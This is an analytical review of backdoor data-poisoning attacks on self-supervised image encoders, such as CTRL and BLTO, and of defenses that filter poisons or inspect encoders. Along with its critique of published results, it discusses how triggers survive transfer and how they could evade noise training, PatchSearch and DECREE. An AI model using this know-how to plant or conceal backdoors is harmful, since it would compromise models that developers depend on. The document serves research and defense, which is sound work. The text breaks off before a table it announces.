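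*DSBA* gives 8/255 as a typical value of $\epsilon$, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ penalizes larger changes without forbidding them. The supplement lists a PSNR of 23.15 dB for the paper's default pair, an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10. That PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 18/255, more than twice $\epsilon$, whereas a strict limit of 8/255 would guarantee at least 30.1 dB. INACTIVE's trigger was also unusually visible on this pair, at 24.1 dB, and neither paper explains why.

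The attack is meant to be stealthy in the frequency domain too, but the Fourier term may make it easier to detect there. For a pattern of a given strength, the term is smallest when a few frequencies hold all of that strength. The term therefore favors isolated peaks in the spectrum, and such peaks make CTRL's trigger easy for a program to find. None of the five scores in *DSBA* measures the spectrum of the added pattern.

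*IPBA* (August 2025) concerns federated training, in which many participants train copies of an encoder on their own images and a server combines the results. Unlike a data poisoner, a malicious participant can choose its loss as well as its data. But the server mixes the attacker's update with those of honest participants, so the attacker has less control over the finished encoder than DSBA's attacker.

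## Whether triggers transfer to unseen victims

An attacker has to finish the poisoned data before the victim starts training, without knowing which SSL method, network architecture, dataset and training recipe the victim will use. The recipe covers settings such as augmentations, batch size, temperature and number of epochs. A trigger transfers if it still works when the victim's choices differ from the ones the attacker prepared for.

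With BLTO, the attacker prepares the attack against one surrogate encoder. Sun and colleagues normally trained this surrogate with SimSiam, using a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100. CTRL has no surrogate, so its transfer just means how much its ASR varies between victims.

### SSL methods

In most of their experiments, Sun and colleagues changed only the victim's SSL method. In one test on CIFAR-10 they also changed the surrogate's. The table gives the ASR for each combination.

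| Surrogate's method | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 91.27% | 94.78% | 84.63% | 90.2% |
| SimCLR | 91.45% | 78.58% | 87.62% | 85.9% |
| BYOL | 71.95% | 76.40% | 74.08% | 74.1% |

Matching the surrogate's method to the victim's hardly helped. The three matched pairs average 84.2% and the six mismatched pairs 83.0%. Against a BYOL victim, a SimSiam surrogate beat a BYOL surrogate by 18 points. The choice of surrogate mattered far more than the choice of victim. Averages for the three surrogates differ by up to 16 points, while those for the three victims differ by less than 3.

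This helps an attacker, who controls the surrogate but not the victim. The attacker could train several kinds of encoder, test each surrogate's trigger on all of them and keep the best trigger. But the table covers only one target class, trucks, and doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. Sun and colleagues don't explain why BYOL makes a poor surrogate. BYOL's second network follows the first slowly, so it may need more training than BLTO allows between restarts of the surrogate, but that is a guess.

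They also attacked MoCo, with a queue of 4,096 vectors. If the MoCo and temperature tables in their appendix are indeed swapped, BLTO's ASR on MoCo was 81.9%, against 26.8% for CTRL, 12.2% for the visible patch and 10.2% without a backdoor. BLTO's ASR would then be about ten points lower on MoCo than on SimCLR.

BLTO's ASR hardly varied between SSL methods when Dai and colleagues tested it, but their test may not have required any transfer. They describe the surrogate as having "the same architecture as the target CL model", and they often use "architecture" to mean the SSL method. If they trained a matching surrogate for each victim, their attacker knew the victim's SSL method, which a real poisoner wouldn't.

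In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, CTRL failed only with MoCo v2. The blur in MoCo v2's augmentations may be the cause. When Chen, Gui and colleagues removed it on CIFAR-10, CTRL's ASR rose from 11.2% to 40.1%. That was still the lowest ASR among the four methods they tested without blur, so MoCo v2 may also have some resistance of its own. Dai and colleagues suggest that MoCo v2's slowly updated copy of the encoder makes it less sensitive to fixed frequency patterns, but this explanation is less likely because BYOL has such a copy too.

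### Network architectures

Sun and colleagues optimized a trigger against a ResNet-18 and used it to poison CIFAR-10, on which victims then trained eight convolutional networks with SimCLR. The ASR ranged from 86.75% on RegNetY to 93.42% on RegNetX, two versions of the same design. It was about as high on a ResNet-50 (90.75%) as on the ResNet-18 (91.27%). Li and colleagues tested CTRL on four of these eight networks.

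| Victim's network | CTRL: clean accuracy | CTRL: ASR | BLTO: clean accuracy | BLTO: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.5% | 85.3% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 76.4% | 79.8% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| SqueezeNet | 74.7% | 54.8% | 79.1% | 88.9% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 76.2% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 87.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that CTRL is insensitive to the encoder model, but this seems inconsistent with the drop in its attack success rate from 85.3% to 38.3% between encoders. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the drop, because CTRL worked twice as often on MobileNet-V2 as on ShuffleNet-V2, although the two were almost equally accurate. The networks must differ in how well they detect a fine color texture, possibly because some reduce the resolution earlier than others. CTRL's finer wave alternates from pixel to pixel, so an early layer that averages neighboring pixels would remove it.

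The two halves of the table come from different training code, so the gap between the attacks is only approximate. Comparisons within each half are more reliable, and they show that CTRL drops by up to 47 points when the network is switched, while BLTO drops by less than 4.

These networks are all convolutional, but many newer encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and compare them with one another. Sun and colleagues optimized a trigger against a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100 and used it to attack a small ViT with 16-pixel patches. The ASR was 82.66%, compared with 96.45% when the victim was also a ResNet-34. This 14-point drop is larger than any in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but an ASR above 80% with a hundred classes is still a successful attack. The ViT was also less accurate on clean images (63.4% against 71.3%), so it may not have been trained as well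 as possible. These results come from one run with one target class, the nautilus.

Dai and colleagues list "limited architecture portability" among the weaknesses of these attacks, but their 2026 test used only a ResNet-18, so it provides no evidence about other networks.

### Data the attacker has not seen

To test an attacker who doesn't have all of the victim's images, Sun and colleagues pretrained the victim's model on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacker could poison only the CIFAR-10 images, and the poisons always made up 1% of the whole mixture. The last column below, which is not in their paper, follows from the poisoning rate if the mixture keeps CIFAR-10's ten classes equally large.

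| CIFAR-10's share of the mixture | Clean accuracy | ASR | Share of CIFAR-10 trucks with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 89.6% | 96.9% | 20% |
| 25% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 40% |
| 1% | 71.8% | 99.4% | 100% |

The attack worked better as the victim's data became less familiar, probably because unfamiliarity wasn't the main thing that changed. The number of poisons stayed fixed while the number of CIFAR-10 images fell, so poisons made up a growing share of the trucks. In the last row, every CIFAR-10 image was poisoned, so the encoder never trained on a truck from that dataset without the trigger. Dai and colleagues argue that clean images of the target class interfere with a backdoor, and that this is why two other attacks failed in their tests. The mixtures removed most of that interference. The encoders in the lower rows were also less accurate and perhaps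 easier to attack.

The experiment shows that BLTO still works when the victim adds a large amount of other data. It doesn't show what happens when the victim's target-class images look different from the ones the attacker optimized on, because the attacker had CIFAR-10 trucks to work from in every row.

In a second test, Sun and colleagues pretrained on poisoned CIFAR-10 and trained the classifier on STL-10. The ASR was 94.7% with SimCLR, 96.2% with BYOL and 87.6% with SimSiam, slightly higher than on CIFAR-10. The two datasets share no images, but nine of their ten classes are the same, including trucks, although Sun and colleagues describe the datasets as totally different, with no overlap. The result therefore shows that the trigger works on photographs from another source, but not whether it works when a developer's classifier uses different categories.

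Li and colleagues tested CTRL in that harder case, but measured how much the trigger reduced the classifier's accuracy rather than how often it produced a target label. With a SimCLR encoder pretrained on poisoned CIFAR-100 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones.

Some of that 35-point drop may come from the trigger degrading the image rather than from the backdoor. In Chen, Gui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with MoCo v2, CTRL's trigger lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 63.7% even though blur had reduced its ASR to about chance. With BYOL, where the backdoor had also largely failed, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Applying CTRL's trigger to a clean CIFAR-100 encoder would show how much of the 35-point drop comes from image degradation alone.

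Chen, Gui and colleagues ran a harder test of their own attack, Noisy Alignment, by pretraining on ImageNet-100 but taking the target class from another dataset. With SimSiam, the ASR fell from 97.1% to 84.3% when the target came from a separate set of ImageNet classes, to 52.1% for STL-10 and to 49.8% for CIFAR-10. With MoCo v2, it fell from 84.8% to 77.1%, 59.0% and 42.9% respectively. A similar test of BLTO would be more informative than the mixtures, because the attacker's reference images would no longer resemble the rest of the victim's data.

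An attacker may also be wrong about the size of the images. Dai and colleagues attribute CTRL's failure on ImageNet-100 to a fixed perturbation becoming too sparse when spread over a 224 × 224 image. Their image-quality scores suggest that the perturbation also became much weaker, since CTRL's LPIPS was 0.093 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.00006 on ImageNet-100.

The DCT settings could cause this. If the transform covers a whole 224 × 224 picture, raising one coefficient by 50 changes a color channel by at most $50 \times 2/224$, or about 0.45 levels, compared with 3.1 levels in a 32 × 32 picture. Rounding to whole numbers would erase a change that small almost completely. An attacker could fix that by raising the coefficient more or by working in 32-pixel blocks. If the trigger in this test was that weak, CTRL failed because the setting wasn't scaled to the picture size, and its failure is little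 evidence about whether frequency triggers can work on large pictures.

BLTO's trigger became more visible instead. Its SSIM fell from 0.953 on CIFAR-10 to 0.825 on ImageNet-100.

### CTRL measured again

Changing the recipe can affect ASR more than changing the method or network. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, CTRL's ASR was 85.3% in Li and colleagues' experiments but 32.2% in Sun and colleagues', although both used the same network type and poisoning rate. In their appendix, Sun and colleagues call the results "a bit different". On CIFAR-100 with BYOL, Sun and colleagues measured a higher ASR than Li and colleagues, 85.67% compared with 42.3%.

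Sun and colleagues' explanation is that better encoders resist CTRL. As support, they point out that their encoder had a clean accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10, close to the 90.6% that SimCLR's designers reported, while Li and colleagues' encoder had about 80%. Sun and colleagues add that real victims would prefer the more accurate encoder. That point is fair whatever caused the gap, because an attack that works only on badly trained encoders is less of a threat.

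The next table shows how both measures changed, in percentage points, from Li and colleagues' experiments to Sun and colleagues'.

| Dataset | Measure | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | +9.3 | +9.1 | +8.3 |
| | CTRL's ASR | −53.1 | −38.0 | −40.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | +13.6 | +11.5 | +8.7 |
| | CTRL's ASR | −15.3 | +43.4 | −18.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy | +28.9 | +31.0 | +33.5 |
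| | CTRL's ASR | +26.2 | +5.3 | −3.6 |

Clean accuracy rose in all nine cases, but the ASR fell in only six. The encoders improved most on ImageNet-100, where CTRL did somewhat better on average. Li and colleagues had shrunk those images to 64 × 64 pixels, so the resolution changed there as well as the recipe. On CIFAR-100, the drops of 15 and 19 points could be chance, since Li and colleagues' results there seem to vary by as much as 30 points between runs. The rise of 43 points with BYOL is harder to attribute to chance, and better encoders can't explain it.

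The explanation fits the results on CIFAR-10 better. Two other groups have since measured CTRL on that dataset, and the table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. The figures from Chen, Gui and colleagues are for training without blur. With blur, ASR on these three methods was between 13% and 22%.

| Source | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Gui and colleagues | 69.1%, 81.1% | 82.3%, 67.9% | 70.4%, 68.5% |
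| Dai and colleagues | 80.3%, 97.9% | 84.9%, about 66% | 80.4%, 93.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 80.5%, 85.3% | 82.2%, 61.9% | 82.0%, 74.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | 89.8%, 32.2% | 91.3%, 23.9% | 90.3%, 34.8% |

Three groups trained encoders with accuracies between 69% and 85%, and CTRL worked at least 60% of the time on all of them. It failed only for the group whose encoders had accuracies near 90%. The comparison also makes the choice of target class a less likely explanation. Sun and colleagues targeted trucks and Li and colleagues targeted a different class, but Dai and colleagues also targeted trucks and got an ASR of 97.9%. The groups used different classifiers too, but that probably matters little, because Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbor measure of entanglement roughly followed the ASR.

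Accuracy may still be a symptom of some other setting. An encoder that ends at 90% accuracy must pass through 80% during training. If accuracy alone determined how close CTRL's triggered images came to the target class, they should have come very close when Sun and colleagues' SimCLR encoder was about as accurate as Li and colleagues', but they never did at any point in training. This suggests that the training recipe matters, though it doesn't settle the question, because an encoder halfway through good training may differ in other ways from a finished one trained with a weaker recipe.

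Sun and colleagues say they based their SimCLR and BYOL training on CTRL's published code, so the extra ten points of accuracy must come from their settings or from changes to that code. They don't say which. One possible cause is the length of training. Chen, Gui and colleagues saw CTRL's ASR decline late in training, and suspect that uniformity gradually weakens the association between trigger and class. But Li and colleagues still had an ASR above 75% after 1,000 passes, and Sun and colleagues' SimCLR run lasted only 800. To find the cause, one could start from Li and colleagues' recipe and change one setting at a time until CTRL stops working.

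Sun and colleagues ran a small version of that test on BLTO. When they halved and doubled the SimCLR victim's batch size and learning rate, clean accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 90.9%, while BLTO's ASR stayed between 89.4% and 92.5%.

### BLTO in other hands

On ImageNet-100, published attack success rates for BLTO differ as much as those for CTRL. Chen, Gui and colleagues measured rates lower than Sun and colleagues' by 45 percentage points with SimCLR, 22 with BYOL and 67 with SimSiam.

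BLTO kept an ASR of 99% with blur in Sun and colleagues' test, so the blur that Chen, Gui and colleagues included can't be the reason. They also used half as many poisons, a linear classifier and a smaller network. Their SimSiam encoder was less accurate, at 65.7% against 74.0%, so if encoder quality played a part, its effect was the opposite of the one seen with CTRL on CIFAR-10.

The number of poisons seems the most likely cause. Dai and colleagues also used a ResNet-18, and their encoders were much less accurate than either group's, yet at a poisoning rate of 1% their ASR was only about ten points lower than on CIFAR-10. Nobody has shown how steeply BLTO's ASR falls on larger images when the poisoning rate drops from 1% to 0.5%.

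All three groups report high success rates on CIFAR-10, but Chen, Gui and colleagues measured rates of 80% to 90% even on clean encoders. If Sun and colleagues' triggers work as well on clean encoders, most of the transfer results above could have been nearly the same without poisoning. A perturbation that makes one encoder represent an image as a truck may well have the same effect on a MobileNet, a BYOL encoder and a classifier trained on STL-10.

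Dai and colleagues' watermarking tests provide some separate evidence. They measured how much a trigger makes the embeddings of unrelated pictures resemble one another:

$$\Delta = S' - S$$

$S$ is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different clean images, and $S'$ is the same average after the trigger is added to all of them. They computed $\Delta$ for encoders pretrained on poisoned CIFAR-10 and for encoders pretrained on clean STL-10.

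| Trigger | Encoder's training data | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Poisoned CIFAR-10 | 0.315 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0.202 |
| | Clean STL-10 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| BLTO | Poisoned CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| | Clean STL-10 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.011 |

CTRL's trigger has almost no effect on an encoder that hasn't trained on it. BLTO's trigger does affect such encoders, at about a third of its full strength for three of the methods and a tenth for SimSiam. For those three methods, the effect was smaller on clean encoders trained on ImageNet-100 or ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, than on those trained on STL-10. STL-10 contains trucks, so this fits the idea that the trigger carries features of trucks.

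The measure shows that triggered pictures move together, but not that they move to the target class, and the clean encoders were trained on other data. It still supports part of what Chen, Gui and colleagues found, and suggests that the poisons contribute more than the group's CIFAR-10 figures imply, since $\Delta$ is roughly three times as large after poisoning.

### Masked images, captions and web-scale data

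The four groups cited here that measured CTRL or BLTO all used SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam or a version of MoCo, which date from 2019 and 2020. Newer encoders often learn in other ways, such as masked image modeling, in which the network predicts hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. This training doesn't involve matching two views, so the usual explanation of how a trigger becomes tied to a class doesn't apply.

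Saha and colleagues tried their visible patch on one such method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), and found the attack less effective. They suggest this may be because MAE doesn't use matched views. But they also fine-tuned the whole network, because MAE did badly with a linear classifier on 1% of the labels. They note that this fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor instead.

*Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls poisoning the pretraining data the hardest scenario for attacking masked image models. Poisoning the later classifier's labeled data is much easier, and altering only 50 images gave an attack success rate of 89.37% on CIFAR-10. To strengthen the pretraining attack, the researchers repeated the trigger patch across the whole image.

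CTRL's waves also cover the whole picture, so they would remain partly visible whichever patches the training code hides, but they are faint. If the network learns by predicting pixel values, a wave that changes a color by about 3 levels contributes very little to the error on a picture whose values vary by dozens of levels, so the network could fail to learn it. With a contrastive loss, a faint feature can be as useful as a strong one for matching two views. This suggests that CTRL and BLTO would do worse on masked-image encoders, but no known result for either trigger confirms it.

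In DINO-style training, one network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. This is closer to BYOL and still compares views of one picture, so there is more reason to expect a trigger to carry over. DINOv2 uses vision transformers, so BLTO's result on a ViT is relevant, but DINOv2 also adds masked prediction to the matching of views, so that result is not enough to show that a trigger would transfer. Neither the original papers on the two attacks nor the 2025 and 2026 re-tests include a DINO encoder.

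Chen, Gui and colleagues attacked CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions. They trained it from scratch on 50,000 pairs. For Noisy Alignment, they made poisons from 250 clean images, which they describe as 0.05% of the data, though it is 0.5%. When they wrote captions describing the target class, the ASR reached 100%. Among the other image poisons they tried on CLIP, the visible patch reached 99.9% and a trigger of Gaussian noise 99.8%. SIG, a pattern of sinusoidal stripes from supervised learning and the nearest of these to CTRL, reached only 59.3%. The victim was a weak model, with a clean accuracy of just 16.2% after training on so little data. Dai and colleagues left out attacks on captioned data because controlling the text is much like controlling the labels.

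The largest dataset in these tests of CTRL and BLTO is ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 photographs in classes of equal size. A scraped collection may be thousands of times larger, with pictures of every size and no fixed number per class. None of these tests checks Saha and colleagues' suggestion that a few hundred poisons might be enough in such a collection. Sun and colleagues came closest with their mixtures, but they kept the overall poisoning rate at 1%. Holding the number of poisons at 500 while adding millions of unrelated pictures would show whether the attack depends on the poisons' share of the whole dataset or only on their share of the target class.

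## Whether filtering finds the poisons

Developers can defend against a backdoor without knowing which trigger the attacker chose. They can filter the training set before pretraining, train in a way that weakens triggers, inspect the finished encoder, or screen the images that reach the classifier. An attack that evades one defense may still fail against another, because the defender examines something different each time.

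| Defense | What the defender examines | Where the trigger is | Methods in this section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training set | Pretraining pictures | On Rottweilers | Activation clustering, PatchSearch, ASSET |
| Robust training | Nothing | On Rottweilers | Gaussian noise |
| Inspecting the encoder | The encoder's responses to test patterns | On no picture | Neural Cleanse, SSL-Cleanse, DECREE |
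| Screening inputs | Pictures sent to the classifier | On cats or anything else | SCAn, DeDe, DEFUSE, Platonic Defense |

A backdoored model places a cat image containing the trigger among the Rottweilers in its embedding space, and a defender can look for that error. A poisoned Rottweiler image belongs there with or without a backdoor, so a method that catches triggered cats may miss the poisoned images that caused the backdoor.

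A detector's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned or triggered pictures that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of clean pictures that it flags.

### Looking for a separate cluster

Activation clustering is a filter for supervised training sets. It takes the embeddings of all pictures with the same label, splits them into two groups and measures how well the groups separate. For a picture at an average distance $a$ from its own group and $b$ from the other, the silhouette score is

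$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

With $a = 1$, the score is 0.75 if $b = 4$ and 0.17 if $b = 1.2$. A class with a high average score may contain poisons that form a separate group.

The method needs labels, so a developer can't apply it directly to an SSL dataset. Li and colleagues supplied the labels and tested it against CTRL, using SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The target class scored lower than some clean classes, so a defender would have investigated the wrong class. Entanglement, the overlap between triggered and target-class embeddings, removes the gap the method is meant to detect.

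SCAn, the statistical contamination analyzer, models an embedding as the typical embedding of its class plus a variation, such as a change in pose or lighting, that follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution from clean pictures. SCAn then tests whether two centers fit the embeddings in a class better than one. A better fit with two suggests that a second kind of picture has the same label.

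Li and colleagues built the model from 1,000 test pictures and applied it to 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean ones. They ran the same test on two supervised backdoors, one with CTRL's trigger and one with a 5 × 5 patch.

| Backdoor | Caught at 0.5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, supervised | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| CTRL's trigger, supervised | 63% | 66.5% | 68% |
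| CTRL in SSL | 28% | 28% | 28% |

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, replacing the patch with CTRL's trigger lowers SCAn's true positive rate by 34 points, and replacing supervised learning with SSL lowers it by another 35. The trigger and the type of learning therefore seem to matter about equally, although confirming this would require testing the patch in an SSL encoder. Against CTRL in SSL, SCAn detects about 28% of the triggered images, and raising the false positive rate to 2% doesn't help.

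These rates don't show how well SCAn would clean a training set. Half of the pictures in the test had the trigger, whereas poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 affects only a tenth of the target class, and a smaller group is harder to detect as a separate cluster. Li and colleagues also designed the attack they were testing, though they chose CTRL's frequencies without reference to SCAn.

Earlier measurements of CTRL and BLTO found that triggered pictures can also form a tight cluster close to the target class. A detector might then detect unusual density even where it can't find a gap. DBCL, a detector for encoders trained on captioned pictures, looks for samples with abnormal local density. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested DBCL on several attacks and reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of flagged pictures that have the trigger. Guessing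 gives about 0.5 when half of the pictures have the trigger. DBCL scored 0.96 against an attack on captioned data, but only 0.47 against CTRL and 0.51 against BLTO.

### Looking for a patch that can be moved

PatchSearch groups the training pictures by their embeddings, so it needs no labels. It searches each picture for the small square that most affects that picture's group assignment, pastes the square onto other pictures, and counts how many of them switch groups. A square with a visible trigger moves many pictures into the target's group, whereas a square of grass moves very few.

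This test depends on the trigger fitting inside the square. CTRL's waves cover the whole picture, so a small square contains only a fragment of them. The defender could cut out a larger square, but in a Rottweiler photograph it would show much of the dog, which may move pictures into the dog group even without a trigger. BLTO's generator computes a separate pattern for each picture, so a fragment from one may not work on another.

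These are reasons to expect PatchSearch to fail, but neither attack's designers report running it. Chen and colleagues tested it on the visible patch of Saha and colleagues, in a dataset where 1% of the images were poisoned and the filter could remove at most 10% of all images. PatchSearch caught 23.1% of the poisons. Retraining on the filtered data did not lower the ASR, which was 58.1%, compared with 51.2% without filtering.

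PatchSearch can also use its most suspicious pictures to train a classifier that recognizes poisons. With this addition, which used 10,000 clean pictures, it caught 98.3% of the poisons and the ASR fell to 0.9%. A classifier could probably learn CTRL's fixed waves too, but it would be hard to correctly identify enough examples to train it.

### ASSET and the cost of a bad filter

ASSET does not assume that the trigger has a particular shape. It needs a small clean dataset $\mathcal{D}_c$ and trains a network to behave differently on poisons. In simplified form, it lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean data while raising the same loss on the suspect data $\mathcal{D}$:

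$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_c}[\mathcal{L}] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\mathcal{L}]$$

If a share $p$ of the suspect data is poisoned and the clean pictures in both sets are alike, the expression equals

$$p\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\mathcal{L}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}[\mathcal{L}]\big).$$

The two pulls on ordinary pictures mostly cancel, and what remains raises the loss on poisons. ASSET then flags pictures with a high loss. The factor $p$ makes detection difficult at low poisoning rates. With 1% poisons, the useful signal is a hundredth of the difference between the two losses, so a small mismatch between the clean pictures in the two sets could hide it. Entanglement also makes detection harder because the network can't easily raise the loss on poisoned trucks without raising it on clean ones.

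Sun and colleagues ran ASSET on CIFAR-10 with BLTO's poisons and measured a true positive rate of 5.39%. They also report a figure of 32.17%, labeled FDR in the table heading but false positive rate in the text and caption.

The text is right and the heading "FDR" is wrong. FDR normally means false discovery rate, the share of flagged pictures that are clean, but the reported 32.17% can't be that share. The test had 501 poisons, and the 5.39% that were flagged come to 27. For 32.17% of all flagged pictures to be clean, 12.8 clean pictures would have to be flagged. Flagging 12 would give 30.8%, and flagging 13 would give 32.5%.

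Because 32.17% is a false positive rate, ASSET removed almost a third of the clean data. If it were a false discovery rate, ASSET would have wrongly removed about a dozen pictures. The next table shows the results for 500 poisons in 50,000 pictures and compares them with removing the same number of pictures at random.

| | Before filtering | After ASSET | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 500 | 473 | about 340 |
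| Clean pictures | 49,500 | about 33,600 | about 33,700 |
| Share of poisons | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

ASSET catches 27 poisons and discards about 15,900 clean pictures, which raises the poisoning rate. Removing the same number of pictures at random would catch about 160 poisons. Because ASSET does so much worse than chance, it must be detecting a difference between poisons and clean pictures, but it is more likely to flag the clean ones. A defender who kept only the flagged pictures would have 27 poisons among roughly 15,950 pictures, a rate of 0.17%. But the defender cannot know that the filter is reversed, and this approach would discard two-thirds of the clean data.

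Sun and colleagues don't explain the reversal. ASSET is meant for several kinds of learning, including SSL, so a failure this severe could come from BLTO or from their test setup. They could have checked by running the same code on the visible patch, but they report ASSET results only for their own attack. They also didn't pretrain an encoder on the filtered data. BLTO's optimization doesn't use ASSET, so the poisons evaded the filter without the attacker preparing for it.

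### Looking at the frequencies

CTRL should be much easier to find in the pictures than in their embeddings, because it adds about the same amount to the same frequency coefficients of every poison. A defender could compute the DCT of each picture's color channels and plot each coefficient's distribution over the dataset. If the coefficient at (31, 31) had a standard deviation of about 5, adding 50 to it would put a poison about ten standard deviations from the average. The defender wouldn't need to know the frequency in advance, since 500 shifted pictures would form a second peak in the plot for the affected coefficient.

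Real photographs are less orderly than this example, and colored text or fine fabric could cause false alarms. The attacker could also vary the frequencies and strengths from picture to picture, which would spread out the peak but perhaps weaken the backdoor. Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and the two 2026 defense papers discussed below report no frequency-based detection test. CTRL's low detection rate with SCAn is therefore weak evidence about whether a simple program could find its poisons.

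The file format may also affect detection. Many JPEG files store color at half resolution by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, which leaves about 55% of CTRL's middle-frequency wave and less than 1% of its finest one. A poison saved in this format would therefore lose part of its trigger before filtering. BLTO has no fixed coefficient to look for, so a defender would have to train a detector on examples of its patterns, and that detector might miss patterns from a different generator.

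### Training with noise

A developer can try to weaken a trigger without finding it. In Li and colleagues' test, noise at 16/255 was too weak to stop CTRL, but noise at 25/255 brought its attack success rate close to chance and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.1 points.

That is a small loss of accuracy for stopping the attack, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much noise to add. The attacker can also respond by making the trigger stronger. CTRL's poisons use a magnitude of 50, and noise spreads evenly over the coefficients, so a magnitude of 100 should need about twice as much noise to hide it. Doubling the magnitude would make the poisons more visible, lowering their PSNR from about 38 dB to 32 dB. It would also force the developer to use a noise level near 50/255, which would probably reduce accuracy further. Li and colleagues tested only their standard attack.

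Neither group of attackers reports a noise test on BLTO. Blur, which many training recipes already include, stopped CTRL but not BLTO in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

### Inspecting the finished encoder

Someone who downloads an encoder can't examine its training data but can search for inputs that make it behave oddly. Neural Cleanse does this for classifiers. For each class, it looks for a small mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that move all pictures into the class when it replaces a picture $x$ with

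$$(1-m)\,x + m\,p.$$

The search should find a much smaller mask for the target class, because the attacker has already trained the model to respond to a trigger. An anomaly index measures how unusual a mask's size is:

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{median deviation}}$$

If the median size is 100 pixels and the median deviation is 10, a mask of 20 pixels has an index of 5.4 and one of 80 pixels has an index of 1.35. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if the index exceeds 2.

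SSL-Cleanse applies the same idea to clusters of embeddings instead of classes. DECREE, which uses neither, looks for a mask and a pattern that make an encoder give nearly the same embedding to every picture. It reports a backdoor if the mask's total weight is less than a tenth of the maximum.

| Inspector | Attack | Result | Backdoor reported if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | CTRL | 0.72 on average | above 2 |
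| Neural Cleanse | BLTO | 1.34 | above 2 |
| SSL-Cleanse | BLTO | 1.56 | above 2 |
| DECREE | BLTO | Not detected with SimCLR or BYOL | below 0.1 |

Li and colleagues ran the CTRL test and Sun and colleagues ran the others, so every result comes from the designers of the attack. Neither group changed its trigger to evade these detection methods. Sun and colleagues wrote their own version of SSL-Cleanse because its code wasn't public, and used Neural Cleanse's outlier test with it. They don't report whether their version detects a visible patch. Li and colleagues also considered MNTD, which learns to recognize backdoored models from examples, but ruled it out because it could require training 4,096 models.

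A trigger that covers the whole picture can have a small mask if the weight at each pixel is low. On a 32 × 32 picture, DECREE's limit corresponds to replacing about 102 pixels completely. A mask with a weight of 0.03 at every pixel has less than a third of that total and can still change each color value by up to 7.7 levels, enough for a wave like CTRL's. So DECREE could in principle represent a faint global trigger, although its search might not find one. BLTO is harder because DECREE looks for a single pattern and BLTO's generator produces a different one for each picture.

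DECREE did better when Chen and colleagues used it to screen individual pictures in their DEFUSE paper. It caught 70.4% of BLTO's triggered pictures with a precision of 66.7%. That is too inaccurate for practical use but well above chance, so an attack can evade inspection of the encoder and still leave a detectable trace in the encoder's inputs.

### Checking an embedding against its picture

Recent defenses exploit entanglement. If a triggered image of a cat is embedded among images of Rottweilers, its embedding doesn't match what the picture shows. A defender can check for this mismatch without searching for a separate cluster or knowing what the trigger looks like.

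DeDe, which Hou, Li and Yao introduced in 2025, trains a decoder to rebuild a picture from its embedding and some visible parts. A large pixel error suggests the embedding doesn't match the picture. The visible parts help the decoder draw a recognizable image, but they also let it do so without relying on the embedding. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on traffic signs by making the trigger patch smaller. When the patch was 4 pixels wide, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but the decoder rebuilt the pictures well and DeDe was worse at distinguishing poisoned pictures from clean ones. A faint trigger should cause the same problem, since it hides almost none of the original picture.

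DEFUSE, from August 2026, gives the decoder only the embedding. It adapts Stable Diffusion XL, a model that normally draws pictures from text, so that the suspect encoder's embedding takes the place of the text prompt. If the encoder embeds a triggered cat as a Rottweiler, the model should draw a dog. DEFUSE then compares the original $x$ with the drawing $\hat{x}$ using a second, trusted encoder $\phi$:

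$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(\hat{x})\big)$$

A low score suggests a trigger. Chen and colleagues used DINOv2 as the trusted encoder because two pictures of the same cat can differ greatly in their pixels. For CTRL, they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. It was 0.90 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with pixel distance.

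The next table gives their results for the two hidden triggers. They report precision rather than false positive rates, so the rates below are calculated by assuming that half of the test pictures had the trigger. This assumption fits the scores near 0.5 for methods that failed.

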